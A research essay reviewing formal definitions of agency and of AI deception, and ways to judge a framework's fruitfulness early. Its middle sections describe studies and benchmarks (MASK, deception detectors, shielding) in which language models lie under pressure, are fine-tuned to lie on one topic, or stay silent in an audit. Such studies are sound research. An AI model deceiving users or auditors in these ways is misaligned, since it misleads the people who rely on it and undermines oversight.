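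MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given utility function, they consider each level of success that the system could achieve and find the most random policy that achieves it. Each of these policies is a model of how something pursuing that goal, with that degree of competence, would behave. They pick the model that best predicts the actual behaviour and compare it with random guessing. For a single decision,

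MEG = average of [log P(action | model) − log(1 / number of options)]

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse also gives this move a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the model's average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, and one that moves at random gets 0.

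A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success, though they mention that one could give it a negative score instead.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" proves that doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the MEG score, that random behaviour always scores 0, and that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it has no influence over. Most people would want a measure of goal-directedness to have these properties. But the square of MEG has them too, so they don't single out MEG the way Shapley's conditions single out one division of the proceeds.

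MEG can give different scores to policies that pursue their goals equally well. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues trained optimal policies for a small grid in which the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. The optimal policy scored 37.8 with one goal square but only 18.9 with four. They explain that more policies do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. This is sensible if the score is meant to reflect how much evidence the behaviour provides, but it doesn't address how strongly the system is pursuing the goal.

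### Relative to what?

All of these definitions depend on how someone describes the system. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, leaving a variable out of the model can turn another variable into a decision or a utility. MEG depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Orseau and colleagues call the probability of agency subjective because it depends on the observer's prior.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent unavoidably depends on a set of choices about how to assess it, which they call a reference frame. On the common account they start from, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to those goals. They argue that none of these four properties is a fact about the system alone. For example, someone using a stick to feel their way may or may not count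 the stick as part of themselves. Attributing goals requires a principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones, because every possible behaviour is optimal for a utility function that gives everything a value of zero, and even a rock could have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. A program that gives a fixed response to each input is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

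Abel and colleagues offer no exact definition of a frame and no proof, and describe both as future work. In physics, a passenger's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but an exact rule converts the speed measured from the platform into the speed measured from the train. Abel and colleagues give no such rule for working out how a thermostat's agency changes when its boundary moves to include the heater. Until someone supplies one, their argument is mainly a reason for researchers to state their choice of frame.

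A framework that Scott Garrabrant first published on the AI Alignment Forum in 2020 makes one of these choices explicit. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each state of the environment, and an outcome in each cell. For example, a driver might choose between a seaside road, which she values at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine, and a highway, which she values at 5 in any weather. If she discovers a country road that she values at 6 in any weather, the table gets a third row, and exact rules relate the old table to the new one. Other rules describe how a company's departments combine into a larger agent, or how a commitment leaves a person with fewer options. The framework assumes that whoever controls the rows can choose freely among them. It describes the relations between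 agents precisely but doesn't offer a test for whether something is an agent.

The agreement that agency is relative is less impressive than it looks. Kenton, MacDermott, Orseau, Abel and their colleagues all draw on Dennett, and many of them worked at DeepMind. Jonathan Richens co-wrote both *Discovering Agents* and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* cites the earlier paper for one of its own four claims. The agreement is much more like several people developing one idea than like Lewis and Aumann arriving separately at common knowledge.

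### Turtles, thermostats and language models

The definitions also disagree about particular systems, which rules out a general proof that they are equivalent. Orseau and colleagues consider AlphaGo's policy network a good example of an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by trial and error generally isn't an agent after training ends, because it no longer adapts when its actions start to have different effects. They instead count the training process as part of the agent.

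Orseau and colleagues' test also differs from MEG. For a wind-up toy that always rolls to the right, "it rolls right" is about as short a description as "it wants to be on the right", so their test gives no strong reason to call the toy an agent. But MEG compares the goal only with random movement, so the toy gets the maximum score for wanting to be on the right.

This literature contains some proofs of equivalence, but they concern other things. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their diagrams of mechanisms can be translated into structural causal games and back without losing anything. Garrabrant and colleagues' tables are exactly what mathematicians call Chu spaces. This lets the researchers use existing results, but it is not evidence that the tables capture agency.

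Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats much as they treat trained policies. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so by their definition the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. MEG can be calculated without knowing how a system was made, and a working thermostat can score close to 0.69 per decision for keeping the room near the right temperature.

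The same reasoning extends to evolution. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea. A hatchling that keeps heading for the street lamps on a lit beach isn't an agent in this respect by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But natural selection would have produced a different response if the sea had always been darker than the land, so the turtle together with its evolutionary history is an agent. The definition doesn't require understanding, though some people will find this result hard to accept because natural selection, unlike a designer, doesn't understand anything.

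On the dark beach, MEG would give the hatchling a high score for reaching the sea, even though it is following the light. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can mistake a goal that usually goes along with the behaviour for the real one, because it considers only the situations a system actually meets. They suggest that testing behaviour under changed conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help.

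Language models are harder to classify. A model's weights are fixed after training, which suggests that it is like the frozen policy. But if a user tells it that the "save" button now deletes files, a good model will stop pressing the button. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people adapt when they are told about such changes, and they mention that ordinary language is an easy way to tell them. A language model seems to pass the same test, at least for changes that can be described in a prompt.

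Under Orseau and colleagues' definition, whether a language model is an agent depends on whether some short goal predicts what it writes. Like AlphaGo, the model has an enormous list of weights. The goal "win at Go" predicts AlphaGo's moves, but there is no obvious equivalent for a system that writes a poem for one user and repairs software for the next. MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring a model's goal-directedness towards its own text. Any system that always gives the same response to the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards giving those responses, so the score would be uninformative. Researchers would have to choose an outcome outside the text, such as whether a program passes its tests, and include the user's instruction among the variables that the goal may depend on.

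### Uses, objections and replies

*Discovering Agents* has the clearest record of use, beginning with its own correction of an earlier analysis. In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Their diagram implied that the system would then have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, point out that developers commonly build such models from past users' clicks. If people began to react differently to the recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the system's policy. By the paper's definition, the system would therefore be influencing people in a goal-directed way. The 2021 diagram didn't depend on how developers built the user model, so it couldn't reveal the problem.

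Kenton and colleagues also respond to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2019 questioned whether people could trust safety conclusions drawn from such diagrams. He was concerned about systems in which one part, the critic, predicts the reward for each action and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. A reasonable-looking diagram of such a system treats only the critic as an agent and wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings. Kenton and colleagues reply that their procedure finds two agents and so would reject that diagram. This deals with the modelling mistake, but they concede that researchers would need a new way of analysing incentives when there are several agents.

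Others have adopted the definition as a component of their own work. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, call it the relevant notion of agency for their purposes because the definition of deception they use depends on how agents would adapt. They applied it to two very simple games. This shows that the definition fits well with related work, but their experiments weren't designed to test whether it correctly identifies which systems are agents.

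Kenton and colleagues make two objections to Orseau and colleagues' definition. The first is that if a system has only one choice between two options, its behaviour already has such a short description that no goal could describe it more briefly. This is a serious problem for the mouse. The second is that a test based on actual behaviour might count the rock in the pipe as an agent. This seems less convincing, because "it stays where it is" describes the rock at least as briefly as "it wants to block the water". A better counterexample would be a system whose complicated behaviour achieves a simple goal by luck, but such systems must be rare.

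MacDermott and colleagues then criticized *Discovering Agents*, although MacDermott and Everitt had helped write it. They describe the mouse problem once with mechanism variables and once without. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only in the first version, even though both represent essentially the same situation, and the paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. *Discovering Agents* does suggest a partial reply, which is that mechanisms are whatever an experimenter can change for long enough that the system could learn about the change. But then whether the procedure finds an agent depends on how long the experimenter waits, and a slow learner might not count as one.

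Broader criticism has come from outside this group. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which cites both Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues, argues that there is no objective way to measure goal-directedness. Orseau and colleagues could largely agree, since they called their own probability subjective. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025), Gardner and Baulin object that broad formal definitions count thermostats and even soap bubbles as agents, and that many definitions rely on properties nobody can measure. The first objection partly applies to MEG, but Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes a thermostat by itself. The second is hard to apply to MEG, which anyone can calculate for a small enough problem. Gardner and Baulin also regard goals as a human interpretation of what are really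 operations on large arrays of numbers. On Dennett's view, that doesn't matter as long as the interpretation improves predictions.

### Neglect and refutation

MacDermott and colleagues hoped that a measure like theirs would help companies track how goal-directed their language models are. Their experiments ran on a laptop and covered only the small grid with the cliff. They warn that the calculation may be infeasible for larger problems. It also requires running many policies in the system's environment, so a company that accepted MEG as correct might still have no practical way to use it.

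In 2025, Everitt and another group of colleagues evaluated commercial language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Instead of using MEG, they measured how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal someone has given it. This is probably closer to what a developer wants to know, and it doesn't require guessing the model's goal. But it measures something different from MEG, so it doesn't show that MEG was wrong.

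Lack of use is weak evidence against a definition. Suppose that 10% of faithful definitions come into routine use within four years, compared with 5% of unfaithful ones. The likelihood ratio for a definition that hasn't come into routine use by then is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which is almost no evidence. Friedell's analysis of common knowledge was sound, even though philosophers largely overlooked it for decades.

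Refuting a definition requires an argument, such as a clear case that the definition gets wrong. Kenton and colleagues' objection about single choices between two options and MacDermott and colleagues' objection about mechanisms are both of this kind, and the faults they describe seem real, though perhaps repairable. But definitions of agency are unusually hard to refute, because a defender can nearly always blame the choice of variables or the boundary. Surviving criticism is therefore also weak evidence that a definition is right, especially if most of the critics know its authors.

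If an AI system proposed a hundred definitions of agency, most would probably get no response. The few researchers who work on the subject could read only a small share of them, and would have to choose which to read before knowing whether they were any good.

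## Reception in alignment research: formal definitions of deception

AI developers already try to measure whether their models deceive people, so a good definition of deception would have more immediate uses than a definition of agency. In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues proposed one in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, using structural causal games. It follows a common philosophical account, on which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that you don't hold yourself. As Sahbane and colleagues state it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

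1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would act differently after observing that φ is false. It intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is its reason for acting as it does. The test is whether the agent would be willing to do something else if the outcome were guaranteed.

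### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues, who include Ward, illustrate the definition with a defender who is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The defender knows which, but the attacker doesn't. The defender retreats or defends, and the attacker sees this and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points if no attack comes, plus 1 point for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). A weak defender's payoffs are therefore:

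| Weak defender's choice | Attacker holds off | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 3 | 1 |
| Defend | 2 | 0 |

In equilibrium the defender always defends, and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak defender who retreated would get 1, so it defends and gets 2.

If the attacker were certain to hold off, the weak defender would retreat and get a payoff of 3. It therefore defends to prevent the attack, so it intentionally causes the attacker's decision to hold off. The attacker holds off, as it would if it could see that the defender was strong, and it would attack if it could see that the defender was weak. So the attacker falsely believes that the defender is strong.

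The defender doesn't believe that it is strong, because to believe this it would have to act differently if it found that it was weak, and it defends either way. By the same test, it doesn't believe that it is weak, although it can see that it is. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, describe such a belief as unidentifiable from behaviour. The result is odd but harmless here, since the definition requires only that the deceiver not share the false belief.

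A more serious problem is that the definition requires S to intend T's decision but not T's false belief. Suppose a shopkeeper, hoping to make a sale, truthfully tells a customer that umbrellas are half price. He buys one because he wrongly expects rain, but she knows it will stay dry. All three conditions hold, yet she hasn't deceived him. Requiring S's action to have caused the false belief would exclude this case.

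### Training agents not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks a policy for deception in every possible situation, and used it in a method called shielding. Training starts from a policy known to be honest and moves to a more rewarding one only if the new policy passes the check. They compared shielding with path-specific objectives, a method that removes the agent's influence on the other player during training.

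Without either method, the agent learned to deceive. In the war game, both methods produced the best honest policy, which by the payoffs above earns 2.8 points on average, compared with 2.9 for always defending. In the second game, one agent sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to another agent, which bets on the number. In about one round in ten, the reporting agent earns more if the other agent makes a particular wrong bet. Shielding again produced the best honest policy. Removing the reporting agent's influence left it with nothing to learn, because it could earn points only by influencing the bet.

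A program can apply the definition, at least in games with two and six possible situations. Sahbane and colleagues warn that checking every situation may become intractable in realistic problems.

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), Ward and other colleagues also fine-tuned language models to answer truthfully except on one topic, such as fruit. Larger models were more consistent overall, but also better at giving false answers only on the chosen topic. Because the researchers trained the models to give these false answers, the result demonstrates an ability and doesn't show whether a model would deceive anyone unprompted.

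Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, later refined the test of intention to handle agents with several reasons. For example, if Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, and no single reason would be enough to make her give, the refined test counts all three outcomes as intended. It doesn't count the newsletter the charity also sends her, because side effects remain unintended even if the agent foresees them.

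### Definitions without intention

Many researchers avoid the question of what a system intends. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Although Goldstein is a philosopher, the definition does not require intention. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses this definition to label models' responses. Another survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its formal definition on the study of deceptive signals in animals.

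Suppose a chatbot gives short answers to save computing time, and these leave many users with a false belief about a drug's risks. This is deception under Park and colleagues' definition, because the chatbot systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of another goal, saving computing time. It isn't deception under the 2023 definition, because the chatbot doesn't shorten its answers even partly to influence users' decisions. A regulator who wants to protect patients has good reason to count this case as deception, while a developer looking for models that are working against the developer would do better to exclude it.

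*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives an example that supports keeping intention in the definition of deception. A system tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like deception to anyone who sees only that run. Biasing the coins would make this happen more often, but the system still wouldn't choose the false report because of its effect on anyone.

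Shkolnikov proposes checking whether a language model favours a false report only when it gains from one. A model that traded can protect its profits by denying it, while a model that didn't trade gains nothing by claiming it did. If the model prefers the false answer in both cases, it is probably unreliable rather than deceptive. In experiments on two families of models, he found some deceptive-looking behaviour without the mechanism that would make it deceptive, but also evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a misleading answer. His test resembles the 2023 definition's, since both check whether the behaviour depends on its effect on someone else.

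### MASK: honesty and accuracy

Evaluators need a definition they can apply to thousands of responses. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what you believe, intending someone to believe it. It distinguishes lying from inaccuracy, which is having false beliefs. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that thinks it was 9% and says so is honest but inaccurate, while one that knows the right figure and says 4% is lying.

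MASK has 1,500 examples. In each, a "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false. The evaluators also ask about the same fact neutrally, at least three times, to find out what the model believes. Another model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if the model's neutral answers are consistent and it contradicts them. Evasive answers don't count as lies.

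Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of examples and Grok 2 in 63%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, but the result is a good argument for distinguishing honesty from accuracy, because a test that combined them could have shown models improving with more computing power.

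Ren and colleagues' definition mentions intent, but they write that they built intent into the scenarios and don't check for it. MASK counts only false statements, so it would miss the estate agent who truthfully says that no buyer has complained about the damp. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, similarly describes deception as an attempt to mislead with untrue information. The scoring rules in *Fig* (2026) require an observable attempt to sustain a false belief or misleading story over several interactions, which excludes a single lie.

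### Who is the victim?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty. One problem is that an apparent lie may be role-play. A MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel.

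MASK would label this answer dishonest. Under the 2023 definition, whether the answer is deceptive depends on who T is. The agent deceives the President within the story, but the President is fictional, and the researcher who wrote the prompt has no false belief about the documents. The same words could have deceived a real inspector who asked the question without seeing the instructions.

Smith and colleagues also asked four models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Three found most categories of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have made the models suspicious, so this is only moderate evidence that the models recognize the prompts as fictional when they answer them.

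Ren and colleagues partly answer this objection. They asked GPT-4o to step out of its role and say whether its earlier answer was true, and its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. This suggests that the model could identify its false statements. But it doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since an actor could also say after a play that his lines were false.

### Conditioned and strategic deception

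Another problem is telling strategic deception from a learned habit. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door, and have no idea what its owner believes. They want deception detectors tested on cases where a system acts because of the effect on someone's mind, and they don't think the dog clearly qualifies.

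The 2023 definition probably does count the dog as deceptive. The dog would have no reason to whine if the owner were going to open the door anyway, so it intentionally causes the owner's decision. The owner falsely believes that the dog needs the toilet. The dog doesn't believe this, since it whines whether or not it needs the toilet. As with the umbrella, the problem is that the definition doesn't require S to be trying to affect T's belief. It may be a good definition for determining whether an agent benefits from another's mistake, but it doesn't pick out the strategic cases that Smith and colleagues care about most.

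The remaining problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case calling itself Qwen was honest. Ren and colleagues anticipated this risk and excluded prompts that present new evidence for a false claim. That should help, but a model could still believe one thing in a neutral conversation and another in a very different one.

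Defining belief by behaviour can still leave it unclear what a language model believes. Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually infer what someone believes from their actions if we know what they want. In the war game, the payoffs define what each player wants. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, so several combinations may explain the same answer. Smith and colleagues still think the problem is solvable, and suggest varying the situation to see how the model responds and studying models that act as well as talk.

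### Reading intentions into models

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes until Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee Nim signed, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming also relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and uses words such as "pretend" and "willing" without enough support.

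In one study they criticize, a model wrote positive comments about a fictional car company on request. When the company later asked it to report any unethical requests, it didn't mention this one. The study called this spontaneous deception, but the model may not have classified the request as unethical.

Following the 2023 definition, researchers could find out by asking the model in a neutral setting whether such a request is unethical, and by telling it that the audit's outcome is already settled. If it reports the request only when its answer can no longer affect the outcome, it was probably staying silent to influence the audit. So the complaint about missing theory and controls is partly an argument for using a definition like Ward's.

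Ward and colleagues also respond to the complaint about mental language, arguing that a behavioural definition lets people talk precisely about a system's intentions without assuming that it has a human-like mind. This explains what the word "intention" means, but it doesn't deal with role-play. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster without behaving like one off stage. An actor improvising the part of a con man would adapt his lies to what the other characters did, so the con man would pass the test of intention, but the result wouldn't show how the actor behaves elsewhere. A model playing a fraudster could still do real harm if it had access to someone's email, whether the intention belonged to the model or to the character.

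### What the field adopted

Few researchers other than Ward and his collaborators have used the 2023 definition directly. Smith and colleagues cite it, along with Park and colleagues' survey, for a one-sentence informal definition. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) gives a separate formal definition, under which a deceptive policy knowingly creates a false belief. Starace and colleagues report that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games did not formally define deception.

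Starace and colleagues adopted the three conditions in their proposed system of safety levels for deception research. But they assess intention at the design level, so an outcome is intentional if it is why someone structured the algorithm as they did. This suits a game character built to lie, but not a language model that deceives people although nobody designed it to, which is the case that worries most alignment researchers.

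MASK spread faster than the 2023 definition. By the end of 2025, xAI had included MASK in its risk management framework, as Smith and colleagues note, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) had used it too. MASK came with prompts and automatic scoring, whereas applying the 2023 definition to a chatbot requires someone to specify the possible situations and work out how the chatbot would respond to changes in them. That difference is enough to explain MASK's faster adoption, even if its labels are less faithful to the concept.

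An AI system's definition of deception would probably also need a test that is easy to run before it was widely used. The system could supply one by writing the prompts and scoring software along with the definition. Ren and colleagues tried generating pressure prompts automatically but found them poor and repetitive, so people wrote the prompts instead. Today's systems may well do better. The definition could then spread more quickly than Ward's did. It would still be unlikely to become the single accepted definition, because regulators, benchmark designers and people looking for scheming have different questions about deception and so have good reasons to keep different definitions.

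## Early signs: can fruitfulness be judged before decades of use?

People usually find out whether a framework is fruitful only by using it for years. Someone who read Lewis's account of common knowledge in 1969 could hardly have guessed that computer scientists would be using the concept to analyse networks fifteen years later. If an AI system proposes a hundred definitions of deception, researchers can't spend fifteen years on each, so they need early signs of which ones are likely to be fruitful.

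### Papers that waited

Citation records give some idea of how long recognition can take. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied 22 million papers, looking for ones that people ignored for a long time and then suddenly cited heavily. Their "beauty coefficient" B compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line from its first year to its best year. If c is the number of citations in a given year and ℓ is the height of the line in that year, then

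B = sum, over all years up to the best one, of (ℓ − c) / max(1, c)

A paper whose citations rise steadily from 0 to 10 over ten years has a B of 0. A paper with no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 10, has a B of 0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 9 = 45. The highest score is 11,600, for a 1906 chemistry paper whose citations rose sharply starting in 2002. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, rose sharply starting the same year.

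Most papers have a low B, but no gap separates the neglected ones from the rest, so Ke and colleagues conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016), which builds on their measure, still calls it more or less rare. Both descriptions fit a distribution with a long tail. Van Raan's *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) finds that the longer a paper is deeply neglected, the less likely it is to recover, and that the chance falls steeply. Neglect is therefore weak evidence against a framework after a few years and stronger evidence after a few decades.

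The reasons for recovery are more discouraging for anyone who wants to predict it. For about 80% of the thousand papers with the highest B, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network went almost unnoticed for 30 years, until researchers began using the network to test algorithms that find communities in large networks. Citations of a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide rose sharply in 2007, a few years after physicists isolated graphene, a related material. Even a careful reader in 1958 could not have predicted this from the recipe.

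Different audiences also discover different papers. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated B twice for each of about 850,000 papers, once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents. The correlation between the two values was only 0.09.

### Which theorems do mathematicians single out?

Some kinds of mathematical work are easier to judge early. Gangloff (2026), who argued in August that current systems can't add new kinds of object, asks in a November preprint, *What makes a theorem interesting?*, whether a computer can predict which theorems mathematicians will single out. He used Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, which has about 237,000 theorems written by hand.

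Gangloff counted a theorem as singled out in any of three ways: contributors listed it among the main results at the top of its file (3,205 theorems), curators linked to it from a list such as "100 theorems", or a comment in the library gave it a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" (1,684 theorems). He then measured features available as soon as a theorem has a proof, including the length of the proof relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results the theorem depends on, the spread of those results across subfields, and how unlikely the statement is under a language model. He fitted a simple statistical model to set the weight of each feature.

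He reports accuracy as an AUROC, which is the probability that, given one theorem that people singled out and one from the same subfield that they didn't, the model ranks the first higher. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Predictor | Main result of its file | On a curated list | Has a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features available at once | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Language model shown the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
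| Both together | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The language model, Qwen2.5-32B (an open model from 2024), rated how significant mathematicians would consider each result. When Gangloff also gave it the proofs, it did as well as the features on main results and named theorems and better on curated lists, probably because it has learned which theorems people teach and survey.

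Adding data on later use to the features changed the scores by at most 0.003. Gangloff infers that people can tell whether others will single out a theorem without seeing it used. That seems right, but it doesn't show that use is irrelevant to a theorem's worth. Contributors can list a file's main results when they write the file, before anyone has used them.

An AUROC of 0.78 is also less useful for searching than it sounds, because only 1.4% of the theorems are main results. A cutoff that keeps 70% of the main results and 30% of the other theorems, which is about what 0.78 allows, would keep 2,200 main results and 70,000 others, so only 3% of the theorems kept would be main results. A ranking like this could help someone decide what to read first, but it would be a poor way to decide what to accept.

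Much the same features predict all three kinds of selection. A single set of weights keeps 91% to 99% of the accuracy above chance for each kind, and it gives higher scores to short statements whose long proofs rest on a deep chain of earlier results. Gangloff applied the Mathlib weights to Metamath, another library of formal proofs. These weights predicted which theorems were on Metamath's list of 100 almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). Both libraries use the same list, so this test is not fully independent.

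### Predicting later choices

Predicting a choice that people have already made may be easier than predicting a new one, since famous theorems leave traces. Gangloff therefore reconstructed the library's curated lists as they stood on four dates between January 2024 and July 2025. He trained the model on each version and had it rank the theorems that weren't yet listed. Its rankings distinguished the theorems that curators later added from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85, and the language model did slightly better. But most of these additions were classics, such as Roth's theorem, that mathematicians had valued long before Mathlib included them. As Gangloff acknowledges, the test is better evidence of how curators work than of where mathematics is going.

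Gangloff's second test comes closer to measuring fruitfulness. In 4,244 papers, mostly from pure mathematics, he compared the results that later papers cited by number with the other results in the same paper. The features scored 0.57, the language model 0.59 and the two together 0.60. Knowing only whether a result appeared in the introduction, and whether its authors called it a theorem or a lemma, gave a better score of 0.625. Adding the features and the language model raised this by 0.025. So Gangloff can predict later citations, but only weakly. The features were also weaker here than in Mathlib, because ordinary papers leave many of a proof's dependencies unstated.

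### Definitions have to be used

Gangloff's results for definitions matter most for formal frameworks, and they are much less encouraging. Contributors list 2,735 of Mathlib's 43,306 definitions as main definitions. Features available immediately predicted which ones with an AUROC of only 0.61, and the language model scored 0.55. Later use was a better predictor, at 0.68. Weights learned from theorems predicted main definitions barely better than chance (0.52). Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for their content and definitions for what they make possible.

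He also checked whether a definition's form predicts how much people will use it. For 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024, features of form did not improve predictions based on the definitions' existing use. This is a harsh test, because early use may already reflect whatever was good about the form. A new definition has no early use, so its form might be a little more useful for prediction.

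Choosing between similar candidates was hard even when the candidates were theorems. Gangloff had a language model write duller variants of real theorems and tested whether the features could be used to identify the original. Once he removed clues from the surrounding text, ranking by the features put the original first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing, and the gain didn't carry over to new kinds of variant. Rival frameworks are often close variants too. Halpern's three definitions of causation, for example, differ only in which suppositions they allow.

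This is one preprint by one researcher, and all its measures record attention, which may not match lasting worth. Current language models might judge definitions better than a 2024 model did. Unlike most of Mathlib's definitions, though, a definition of deception has to match an everyday concept, and none of the features measure how well it does.

### Teaching a program what to develop

A program that invents concepts has to guess which ones are worth developing. HR, one such program, used measures that its developers wrote by hand. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to learn such measures instead.

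In their environment, FERMAT, a program starts with a few concepts and can define new ones, state conjectures and send them to an automatic prover. Its nine rules for making definitions resemble HR's. One FERMAT rule turns "x times z equals y" into "there is some z such that x times z equals y", which defines divisibility. The program earns a point whenever it reaches an item on a fixed list of known concepts, conjectures and theorems. For number theory, the list has 180 items from an introductory textbook.

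The learning method, EvoAbstract, has a language model write short programs that score how interesting a concept is. Each program guides a series of 60-second explorations, and the language model then writes new programs based on the ones that earned the most points. Every eight rounds, it also extracts useful pieces of the best programs so that later ones can reuse them.

Starting from basic arithmetic, the best programs from EvoAbstract found an average of 24 items on the list. Random choices found 4.4, and the best of HR's measures, which favours concepts built in few steps, found 8.6. The programs rediscovered powers and prime numbers. Reusing pieces made little difference. The method found 22.4 items without reuse, and the results with it varied widely between runs. From the other two starting points, the version without reuse did slightly better.

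So a system can learn a better measure of which concepts are worth pursuing than the one HR's developers gave it, at least for elementary mathematics. But Tsoukalas and colleagues could reward the right concepts only because a textbook had already listed them, and nobody has such a list for a new framework. The team didn't test whether a measure learned on old concepts would also recognize good new ones, and Gangloff's results for definitions suggest that this would be difficult.

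### Must good output come with trivia?

A measure learned from past choices could also reject whatever past mathematicians overlooked. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this risk in *Flood and Harvest*. They consider a generator with a perfect proof checker. Each statement it produces is false, trivial (provable but worthless) or valuable. The checker identifies the false statements, but the generator can learn what is valuable only from the literature, where valuable statements appear one at a time and some may never appear.

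In the main example, the whole numbers stand for statements, all of which are provable. Either every even number is valuable or only a fixed share α of them is. The literature lists exactly that share in either case, so both possibilities fit everything the generator will ever read. It may miss most of what is valuable if it stops trying the unlisted even numbers, but it may produce trivia forever if it continues.

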